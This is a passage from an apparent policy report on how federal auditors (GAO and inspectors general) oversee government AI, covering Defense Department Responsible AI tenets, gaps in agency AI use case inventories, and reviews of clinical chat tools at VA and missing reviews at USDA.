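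GAO made a still weaker recommendation to OMB in March 2026. It assessed whether OMB's AI guidance dealt adequately with privacy by comparing the guidance with a list of risks that experts had identified. It then recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks that agencies "should consider" when they update their policies. Even if OMB did so, an agency would only have to think about the risks. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

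Auditors can still make precise findings with a voluntary standard. OrangeSlices AI, a site that covers federal contracting, summarizes a GAO review of AI that the Department of Homeland Security used in cybersecurity to detect personal information. GAO compared the department's work with 11 practices from its own framework. The department had fully implemented four, implemented five to varying degrees, and not implemented two: documenting the sources of the data used to develop the system and assessing whether that data was reliable.

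GAO made eight recommendations to the department. The audit's findings are as informative as a list of broken rules, and an engineer could act on them. But a department that doesn't follow GAO's framework breaks no rule, so the findings did not oblige the department to check the data before using the system further.

### The Defense Department's commitments

When GAO reviewed the Defense Department's efforts to make its AI safe and trustworthy, which the department calls Responsible AI, it had to measure them mainly against the department's own promises. The department made the first of these in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that a person or an automatic mechanism can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. In May 2021 the deputy secretary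 issued a memorandum with six tenets for putting the principles into practice. In 2022 the department followed with a plan that divided 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", among its offices.

Officials took the tenets seriously but did not have to follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

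The department counted 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO's report of October 14, 2026. They include Maven, which detects objects in images and video to help commanders locate them. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. All ten had taken at least one step to put the governance tenet into effect, and nine had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies. But four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use.

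GAO cautions against applying these answers to the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Officials were also describing their own projects, so their answers do not establish whether any of the systems worked. Some respondents described obstacles outside their control. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the review by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, mentions an Air Force complaint that suppliers had revealed too little about their proprietary models. The Marine Corps reported that it could not use the department's Responsible AI tools in its classified environment.

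GAO found clearer problems in the offices that were supposed to support these projects. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's AI policy, had permission from 2023 to employ ten people in its Responsible AI division, including an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganization. The council where the services discuss Responsible AI problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they faced during that gap. By April 2026, about four years after the department made its plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

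The department's priorities also changed while GAO was working. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, as saying the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." Supporters saw the move as a step toward a uniform, AI-first approach across the department.

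In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new strategy that prioritized speed and called for an "AI first" force. The department's 2022 plan had presented Responsible AI as a way to build trust in AI, and so speed up adoption, by following the ethical principles. Under the new strategy, Responsible AI also means using models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A supplier's terms of use might contain such constraints. Hegseth told the AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

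Hegseth reasoned that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, and a military competing with others may judge them to be high. But GAO began its audit in September 2024, when Responsible AI had its earlier meaning, and the department redefined the term before GAO finished. An agency that writes its own standard can change it during an audit without outside approval.

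### What GAO asked Congress to do

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. It had done neither by October 22, though only eight days had passed since GAO published the report.

GAO's earlier recommendations are a better test, because the department has had years to act on them. In March 2022 GAO recommended that the department issue guidance defining who is responsible for what when its organizations collaborate on AI, and the department agreed. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter for the AI office that October, followed by a directive on roles. The charter appeared in November, but the directive did not, and the reorganization then required changes to the charter. As of August 2026, officials expected to finish in April 2027, five years after the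 recommendation.

A review in December 2023 had a similar outcome. GAO found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce, and recommended that it assign responsibility for doing so and set a timeline. The department partly agreed, estimated that it would complete some of the work by March 2027, and said it needed more money. As of September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information.

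In the October 2026 report, GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. The department had agreed to them, at least in part, but left them unfinished for years without breaking any rule. When no rule requires an agency to act on an auditor's advice, the auditor can repeat it or ask Congress to make it mandatory.

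The request suggests that GAO thought agreement and publicity were not enough to get this work done. The recommendations concern responsibilities and staffing, so even if Congress made them compulsory, the department could still deploy an AI system that did not follow the department's own tenets. Congress or the department would have to decide separately to make the tenets binding.

Voluntary criteria led to some changes. The department carried out the other six recommendations from GAO's 2022 review, which produced a broader AI strategy, a process for reviewing it every year, common terminology and plans for performance indicators. Most of these involved writing a document. The remaining recommendation does too, but that document would settle which organizations have authority over AI, which may explain why it has taken so much longer.

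### When a rule is withdrawn

Civilian agencies have more binding rules than the Defense Department's tenets, but a president can revoke some of them at any time. One of the 35 recommendations in GAO's 2023 review of civilian agencies was that OMB publish the AI policy roadmap. GAO later counted that recommendation as done because of Executive Order 14110.

OMB had disagreed with the draft recommendation. According to GAO, OMB argued that the October 2023 order already listed its tasks and deadlines, which made the roadmap unnecessary. GAO accepted this argument six months before President Trump revoked the order.

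In September 2025 GAO noted the revocation and reported that agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations as of July. It still counted the roadmap among the four, although President Trump had withdrawn the document GAO had accepted in place of the one Executive Order 13960 called for. That order was still in force, and OMB's later memoranda may serve some of the same purpose as the withdrawn document. A closed recommendation shows what an agency had done by the date GAO checked, and the agency or the president may later undo it.

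GAO had also audited compliance with 13 selected requirements of Executive Order 14110 on AI management and hiring, and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them as of June 2024. The order, which supplied the audit's criteria, was revoked seven months later. Other rules kept some of its requirements, such as the one that each agency have a chief AI officer.

Several related recommendations from the 2023 review have made little progress:

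| Recommendation | Rule or policy involved | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OMB should issue guidance on AI, including a template for agencies' plans | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Open; OMB had met most of the requirement by May 2024 but not supplied the template |
| OMB should publish a policy roadmap | Executive Order 13960 | Closed in July 2024 because of Executive Order 14110 |
| The White House science office should tell agencies which of them must plan for regulating AI | OMB memorandum M-21-06 | Open; the office disagreed |
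| Ten agencies should plan to bring each AI application into line with the order or retire it | Executive Order 13960, section 5 | Not implemented by any of the ten as of July 2025 |

FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reported that the White House science office had not changed its position in the dispute. Some of the ten agencies had also tied their plans to documents that the government later withdrew. The Department of Education agreed to its recommendation only insofar as it referred to Executive Order 13960 "as amended by EO 14110". The Treasury pointed to a plan it intended to publish under OMB's 2024 memorandum, which OMB replaced in 2025.

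The template for agencies' plans has a firmer basis because a statute requires it, and only Congress can repeal a statute. GAO still listed templates among OMB's duties in September 2025, although OMB officials declined to meet GAO for that review. But the section 5 plans show that binding criteria don't ensure compliance. GAO could say plainly that agencies had not complied with the order, yet in July 2025, more than four years after it took effect, ten of them still had not done what GAO recommended.

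### Can auditors create their own norms?

Supporters of audits can reply that auditors don't have to wait for Congress or OMB to write rules. When GAO publishes the questions it will ask, a careful manager can prepare for them before launching a system, so audits can improve even systems that GAO never examines. GAO wrote that it created its framework partly because organizations need to understand how auditors will evaluate their AI, and it warned that "we cannot afford to be reactive" to the technology's risks. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, said in *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from the defense communications association AFCEA, that the framework turns broad aspirations into practices, procedures and questions.

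The Defense Department offers the best evidence that an agency adopted the framework. Its November 2023 AI strategy included all four of GAO's principles, so GAO closed its recommendation to "consider" the framework. One of those principles is monitoring, but in the 2025 survey three of ten respondents did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored. The department had included monitoring in its strategy without ensuring that every project team had a plan for it. Its January 2026 strategy set different priorities.

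Other signs of influence are weaker. GAO (2026) refers to the framework in its own AI strategy, which is to be expected. Dennis Mayo of GAO emailed NIST about the framework while NIST was preparing its own (*Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*, 2021). The two frameworks share some themes, but so do many other AI guidelines, and the email is not evidence that NIST borrowed anything. In testimony about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO said only that the department and other agencies "can use" its framework.

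Auditors' norms matter most when an agency writes them into its own regulations, because its inspector general can then cite a rule. The agencies most willing to do that are probably those that already take the risks seriously, while an agency determined to move fast can decline. Congress or OMB could make the practices mandatory for all agencies, which would give auditors firm criteria. But several of the practices, such as checking the data used to develop a model, should happen before launch, so mandating them would add upfront requirements rather than replace them with audits.

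## Do AI use case inventories show auditors where AI is being used?

Auditors can't assess an AI system until they know it exists. They can start with the AI use case inventory that most civilian agencies must publish each year, but agencies write these inventories themselves, so an auditor who samples from one will miss any system the agency left out. GAO and the inspectors general can also demand contracts, security files and other records, though searching those for unlisted AI takes far more work than reading an inventory.

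### What an entry contains

Each entry describes one use of AI, so a single product can appear several times. The Justice Department, for example, has separate entries for Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a records search product, at two of its bureaus. An agency creates an entry by answering a questionnaire, which changes from year to year. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) counted 10 fields in the 2023 inventory, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

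The 2025 fields include the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, its vendor, the data behind it and whether it has an authorization to operate (ATO). The agency also states whether the use is high-impact. If a high-impact system is already in service, the agency must report on the safeguards M-25-21 requires.

GAO describes how the Department of Homeland Security, for example, compiles its inventory. An inventory manager in each part of the department is responsible for the accuracy of its entries, and consults technical staff and AI officials about whether a use belongs on the list. A department-wide inventory lead then reviews the submissions, so everyone involved works for the department. Almost half of the plans that agencies wrote for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum did not say how the agency would make sure its inventory was complete, according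 to a Stanford white paper that Das and colleagues cite.

The inventories exclude some AI by design. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the public reporting requirement. Since 2025, agencies have also reported common commercial tools in a separate file, where they state only whether they use such tools for each of 20 tasks, such as summarizing a long report. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. An auditor can learn from the file that an agency has Copilot, but not what data employees enter into it or who checks the results.

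### Missing and mistaken entries

GAO's first broad check of the inventories, published in December 2023, covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, and the other three had reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at the other 15, such as entries that left out the stage of development or whether the agency could release the information. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

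An auditor looking for AI systems in operation needs to know what stage each use has reached. GAO counted 228 uses in production and 516 planned, but the stage of another 346, more than a quarter of the total, was unknown. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory in response, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

Two months after the broad review, GAO examined Homeland Security's AI for cybersecurity. The department had listed two uses, and officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department acknowledged that it did not confirm whether the uses it listed were AI. It adopted its current review procedure in October 2024 in response to GAO's recommendation, which GAO then closed.

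Missing entries can keep AI systems out of an audit altogether, a more serious problem than the time auditors waste on mistaken ones. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). It published its first in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, and listed seven uses. SBA officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had published nothing earlier, because it lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that officials believed they had nothing to report from 2021 to 2023, and that in 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it.

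The SBA did have AI use to report. During the pandemic, it used a machine-learning tool to decide which Paycheck Protection Program loan applications its staff should review first, and it even mentioned its use of AI in press releases. Yet MeriTalk reported that officials had told GAO in an earlier review that the agency had never had any AI use cases. GAO concluded that the tool relied on existing warning flags and did not look for new suspicious patterns, which limited its ability to catch complex fraud. An auditor relying on the SBA's inventory would not have known the tool existed.

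In May 2026, about five years after the first missed inventory, GAO recommended that the SBA establish policies for reporting its AI and document its decisions, and the agency agreed. By then the SBA had paused all of its AI except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, so the recommendation may improve future inventories but came too late to help anyone oversee the loan tool while it was in use.

An incomplete inventory is harder to detect than a missing one because the reader needs a second list for comparison. Immigrant rights groups obtained such a list for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that, according to these records, ICE was operating roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when its public inventory listed only 23. The two numbers may not count the same things,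 since one tool can have several uses, and an agency may lawfully withhold some entries. The records list 62 active systems at Customs and Border Protection, close to the roughly 60 now on that agency's public page.

An inspector general can make this comparison without a lawsuit. Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed in its internal inventory but left out of its public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the comparison can't reveal a system that a bureau never reported to headquarters, because the internal inventory would omit it too.

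### Following a system from year to year

The number of entries in OMB's combined files rose from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies are using more AI, but the totals also depend on what agencies are required to count. GAO's figure of about 1,200 for fiscal year 2022 is well above the 710 in the 2023 file. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance clarified the definition of research and development. When GAO used the inventories to measure growth at 11 agencies, it judged the data reliable enough for "a general overview" of the number and type of uses.

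Totals also can't show whether a system has become safer or its agency has only changed the description. Das and colleagues tried to find out by tracing individual uses through all three years. They compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped clean and written over, because each release replaces the previous account instead of amending it.

Tracing a use was difficult because the inventories have no permanent identifiers. The 2024 file had no identification numbers at all, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and agencies often changed the names of their systems. The researchers matched entries within each agency in three steps:

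1. They linked entries whose titles were the same after minor differences in formatting were removed, using the bureau's name to separate duplicates. They also linked long titles when one began with the other.
2. For the remaining entries, they calculated how similar each possible pair was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used an algorithm to find the best set of one-to-one matches.
3. One researcher read the most promising pairs and accepted or rejected each one, or marked it as uncertain.

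The similarity score gave most weight to the title:

score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

A pair reached the human reviewer only if it scored at least 0.48 and either the titles, or the titles and descriptions combined, were similar enough. For example, the reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

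The first step linked 1,162 entries from 2024 to entries from 2025, and human review added 170 links, for a total of 1,332. The other 801 entries from 2024, nearly two-fifths of that year's list, had no accepted match. Some of those uses may have ended, while others may have merged with another use or changed too much for the method to recognize. An auditor checking whether an agency had dealt with a problem system from one year's inventory could therefore have trouble finding that system in the next year's.

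### How an agency's label decides what it reports

The most important field in an inventory entry is the impact label. An agency that labels a deployed use "high-impact" must answer questions about safeguards: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training and appeals. If it labels the use "presumed high-impact but determined not", it can skip those questions but must justify the label in writing. If it chooses "not high-impact", it can skip both the questions and the justification. M-25-21 also requires those safeguards only for high-impact AI.

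Das and colleagues compared the labels of the matched uses in 2024, when the categories were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with their labels in 2025:

| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both (272 uses) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045 uses) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

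Of the 272 uses in the more closely supervised categories, 44 (about one in six) were outside the high-impact category a year later. Only 13 of the 1,045 uses that had been in neither category became high-impact.

Some of the 44 changes may have been correct. An agency might have been too cautious in 2024, or it might have changed how its staff used the system. The new definition probably doesn't explain most of the changes, because OMB merged the two older categories into one that covers the same kinds of effects. An auditor needs the agency's reasons to tell a sensible correction from an attempt to avoid the safeguards, but agencies gave no reasons for 18 of the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact".

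The written justifications for labeling a system "presumed high-impact but determined not" are often little better. In the whole 2025 inventory, 110 entries had this label and 109 included a justification, but the researchers found only 69 different texts. All 32 Justice Department entries with this label used the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition and asserts that the system does not meet it. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the rights-impacting category even though it described the system's outputs identically in both years.

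Other agencies gave reasons that an auditor could at least investigate. Homeland Security wrote that one system's results could serve only as investigative leads and could not determine any enforcement action. An auditor would need to ask how analysts weigh a match, which the department did not explain. Customs and Border Protection defended its label for facial matching at airline check-in by noting that travelers could choose not to use the matching. In several entries, the Department of Energy wrote that the system was still in development and that the department had not yet determined its impact.

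Parts of the same department sometimes disagreed about whether a tool was high-impact. PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, had two inventory entries in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Such a contradiction is useful to an auditor because both entries describe the same kind of score, so at least one label needs explaining.

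Homeland Security relies heavily on the intermediate label. Its January 2026 inventory lists 238 uses, of which it classified 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not, 55 as high-impact and 134 as not high-impact, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. The 49 include ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE find people. The department argues that officers validate these leads before acting, so the output is not a principal basis for their decisions. Tech Policy Press objects that the tool helps ICE choose which neighborhoods to raid. To settle the disagreement, an auditor would have to look at actual cases and see how much officers rely on the tool.

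When an agency changes a system's label, it can also delete information it has already published. In July 2026 the department posted an update in which Customs and Border Protection lowered the classification of an identity-checking app for travelers. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the agency gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it."

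A tool's stage of development also affects whether the minimum practices apply, because limited pilots are exempt. ICE moved its license plate tool from deployed back to pilot without explanation and removed its answers on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The Department of Homeland Security had said the tool went into operation in September 2025.

In the July update, ICE also changed the status of a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews from "pre-deployment" to "deployed" and gave June 2025 as its start date, which means the January inventory was wrong. Auditors who chose only deployed systems from the January list would have missed a tool that had been in use for months.

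### Answers that appear and disappear

An agency can also leave a required field blank. Das and colleagues examined four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025: how they obtained the system, what data it used, whether it involved personally identifiable information and whether it had an ATO. They excluded cases where the rules no longer required an answer, so that a change in the questionnaire would not look like withholding.

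Two departments accounted for most of the changes. The Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the answers that were blank in 2024 and filled in by 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84 percent of the answers that were dropped. On the ATO question, for example, agencies filled in 110 blanks, 105 of them at Justice, and dropped 89 earlier answers, 84 of them at VA. Such large shifts within one department probably reflect how its staff completed the form that year more than changes in dozens of separate systems.

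VA's entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score became less detailed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 VA described the data behind the score in detail, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and stated that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions on data, demographic variables and personal information blank. An auditor investigating possible bias would learn more from the 2024 entry, if they knew to look for it.

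VA also left many of the questions on safeguards unanswered. Agencies did not describe the potential impacts of 102 deployed high-impact uses, about 45 percent of all such uses across the government, and 94 of the 102 were VA's. After the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, VA completed its answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require answers. OMB's combined file does not distinguish answers that are still pending from answers an agency failed to give.

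Completed fields can also be hard to interpret. The Department of the Interior answered "yes" to the ATO question for about 75 percent of its matched uses in 2024, and "no" for about 88 percent in 2025. An ATO may cover a larger system that contains the AI, so the department might have changed how it read the question without changing any authorization. The field alone would therefore not support a finding like the one about missing ATOs at the Department of Agriculture.

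The study relies on what agencies published, so it can't show whether they carried out the safeguards they reported or neglected those they left blank. It also examined the uses with the most reporting duties more closely than the entries for lower-impact AI, which make up most of the inventory.

### Finding AI without relying on the inventory

Auditors could instead look for AI use in what an agency produces. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this approach on 3,068 public documents from ten government-related sources, four in the United States and six in China. They ran each document through Pangram, a commercial program that divides a text into sections, classifies each one and estimates what fraction of the whole is AI-generated. They used documents from 2021, before language models were widely available, as the baseline.

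The 2021 scores were close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. On average, the program flagged 5 percent of the text in the American documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 11 percent. The highest American score was 10 percent, for the Army journal *Military Review*, and news releases from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scored 8 percent. Both sources are part of the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory requirement, so the method can detect AI use where no public inventory exists.

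An auditor could not base a finding on these scores. *Military Review* publishes essays, and an author who drafts one with a chatbot may not be using an official system. Only 13 of the DARPA releases were from 2026, so that estimate is very uncertain. Detection programs can also misjudge unfamiliar kinds of writing, and writers can evade them. The researchers, who were partly funded by Pangram, recommend using changes in the scores to decide which sources to examine more closely, not to prove anything about a single document.

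The greater limitation is that the method finds only AI that writes published text. A model that ranks benefit claims or matches faces produces no such text, and many of the systems that could do the most harm are of this kind. To find those, an outsider has to search other records. Das and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lurie and co-authors that compared the AI inventory with federal notices about databases of personal records and requests to collect information from the public. Agencies produce all three, but under different laws, so a system missing from one might appear in another. Lurie and co-authors found it hard to follow systems across the three sources because, again, the sources shared no identifiers and agencies described their systems at different levels of detail.

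GAO and the inspectors general have an advantage over these researchers because they can ask for unpublished contracts, security authorizations and internal lists. The SBA's press releases, ICE's internal records and Homeland Security's unpublished entries all revealed AI that the public inventories omitted. An auditor who cross-checks sources like these can find systems an agency forgot or chose not to report, but has to do this one agency at a time.

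### A complete entry for a system that works badly

In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. That is an improvement on GAO's earlier findings about the department, but it does not show whether the systems gave accurate results or how they affected people.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for AI transparency, and that the public could not use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. The January filing could be complete, as GAO said, and still reveal too little, because OMB asks for very little information about performance.

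The entry for Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app that ICE has used since May 2025, illustrates the problem. The app sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems that Customs and Border Protection operates. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. The entry's answer to the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gives no monitoring results and no error rate.

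None of the 36 fields in the 2025 inventory calls for an error rate. A face-matching tool that misidentifies one person in 50 could have exactly the same entry as one that misidentifies one in 50,000. In 2024, OMB did ask agencies whether documentation such as performance metrics was available for internal review, and agencies reported that it was complete for only 17 percent of entries. OMB dropped the question in 2025.

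An auditor can still learn from the Mobile Fortify entry which agency runs the matching systems and that ICE does not test them. The entry includes a claim about monitoring that the auditor can ask ICE to prove. Blank fields, unexplained downgrades and contradictory labels can also help GAO or an inspector general decide which systems to examine first. But to find out how often the app is wrong, the auditor would have to obtain test results or compare a sample of its matches with people's true identities.

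The same was true of Hurricane Score, which ICE introduced in 2019 to estimate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The department listed false positives and bias as risks in its 2024 inventory, but only false positives in 2025, and it did not explain the change. Mackler points to a more specific fault, which is that the score took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. People under stricter supervision were therefore more likely to be rated high-risk, which could then justify even stricter supervision. An auditor could confirm this loop by examining the model's inputs and following people's scores over time. ICE had retired the tool by July 2026, after about seven years in which it could influence how closely the agency watched people.

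## What have auditors found in AI systems already in use?

Between January 2025 and June 2026, federal auditors published broad reviews of AI at four civilian agencies: the Department of Homeland Security, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They found that each agency had fallen short of the rules or accepted practices for managing AI. None of the reviews was designed to measure how often a system gave a wrong answer, so they are good evidence on whether agencies take precautions but weak evidence on whether the systems work.

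### Chat tools in VA health care

VA staff may enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools the department offers them, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which the department created. A clinician pastes in material such as an appointment transcript, adds an instruction (a "prompt") and receives a draft note or a summary. The clinician can copy the result into the patient's medical record or use it to help decide on treatment.

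On October 14, 2025, the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing how the Veterans Health Administration, VA's health care system, used these tools. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the IT office. OIG published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, on June 11, 2026.

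VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked for indirect evidence. One of the department's online forums on AI had 10,997 active users over 90 days. An application that staff had built for sharing prompts held 135 prompts. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and 6 for other purposes. Nobody at VA centrally evaluated these prompts or the text the tools produced from them. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for their review. They used only prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the originals.

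A chat tool can invent a fact or leave one out. The inspectors cited a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and co-authors, which found a fabrication rate of 1.5 percent. The researchers judged 44 percent of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were similarly serious. The inspectors did not measure either rate for VA's own tools.

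OMB's memorandum M-25-21 presumes that AI uses in patient diagnosis and treatment are high-impact, but VA had not classed either chat tool that way, so it did not apply the memorandum's minimum practices. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. One leader told them the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspectors acknowledged that this fit the memorandum's instruction to remove bureaucratic obstacles, but noted that OMB also requires precautions proportionate to the risk.

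VA also had no way to identify which notes AI had helped to write, so if a clinician discovered a dangerous error in one note, the department could not search for others like it. The inspectors searched the health system's database of medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI could still have caused harm that the database didn't attribute to it, because the reporting form had no category for AI, and a manager who files a report according to what happened to the patient may not know that a chat tool contributed.

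### A similar tool with stricter safeguards

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. It does much the same job as the 56 note-writing prompts, but VA had classed it as high-impact and so applied the minimum practices to it, including testing before deployment and additional human oversight.

Because the department, the rules and the task were the same but the label differed, the comparison is good evidence that the label determined whether VA applied the safeguards. VA also tested the AI-written notes from one tool, which makes it harder to argue that such testing was impractical.

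The comparison can't prove that Ambient AI Scribe is safer for patients. The inspectors did not measure the error rate of either kind of tool, and their report contains no results from VA's tests. A chat tool is also much harder to test thoroughly because it accepts any prompt an employee writes, whereas Ambient AI Scribe does one job in a pilot program. VA may have given the scribe a stricter label because its clinical purpose was obvious. With only one such comparison in one department, nobody can separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of these differences.

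M-25-21 was already in force, but VA's own classification kept the chat tools outside the rule's safeguards, so the case doesn't show that upfront rules are enough either. The inspectors challenged that classification, which nobody with authority over the tools had done. The audit was useful here mainly because the inspectors had an upfront rule to invoke.

### How fast VA responded

The inspectors' report gives no launch date for either chat tool, so it does not establish how long clinicians had used them before the review began. VA had known about the general risk since at least July 2023, when it issued guidance warning that generative AI "introduces new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety.

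| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | VA issues guidance on the risks of generative AI |
| October 14, 2025 | The inspectors begin their review |
| October 20 to November 12, 2025 | A government shutdown stops their work |
| January 15, 2026 | The inspectors publish an early warning |
| May 19, 2026 | VA's under secretary for health responds to the draft report |
| June 11, 2026 | The inspectors publish the final report, with three recommendations |
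| April 2027 | VA's target for completing all three |

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum, gave VA's leaders an early warning that the health administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors issued it three months after they started, despite losing more than three weeks to the shutdown, so auditors can evidently warn of problems long before they finish a report.

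VA's AI leaders had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. Soon after the warning, they gave the center a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI. In 2025 the center had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the error-reporting system, to add AI to the system's list of causes, but the two had reached no formal decision. After the warning, the center made plans to include an AI category in the next update. It also wrote safety information for VA to include when introducing new AI tools.

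These steps should make errors easier to notice, but they do little to prevent them. The final report mentions no pause in clinical use, and by then VA had enabled web search in Copilot Chat. The under secretary agreed with two of the three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the other, that VA define the clinical uses it will permit. The target date of April 2027 is 15 months after the early warning.

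VA's plan for those months includes performance tests and impact assessments before staff use general-purpose AI tools in clinical work. If VA carries out the plan, the main result of this after-the-fact review will be new upfront requirements.

### Missing reviews at the Department of Agriculture

Inspectors at VA could dispute a decision about whether the tools were high-impact, but those at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) found no record of any such decisions. The USDA Office of Inspector General selected eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested that they might be high-impact and asked for the supporting documents. The office of the chief information officer had not performed or documented the required reviews.

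The inspectors chose the eight uses most likely to need a review, so the missing documents are more worrying than they would be in a random sample, though eight uses chosen this way can't provide a reliable rate for the whole department. The missing documents also weaken the strongest sanction in M-25-21, the order to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, because a department can't tell which systems to stop until it has worked out which are high-impact. The inspectors reported that Agriculture had not met the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices.

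Only nine of the department's 82 operational AI uses had an authorization to operate (ATO), and two of those nine lacked required documents in the department's security database. Officials also told the inspectors that they had not updated or written any policies to address AI, although OMB's deadline for doing so was December 29, 2025.

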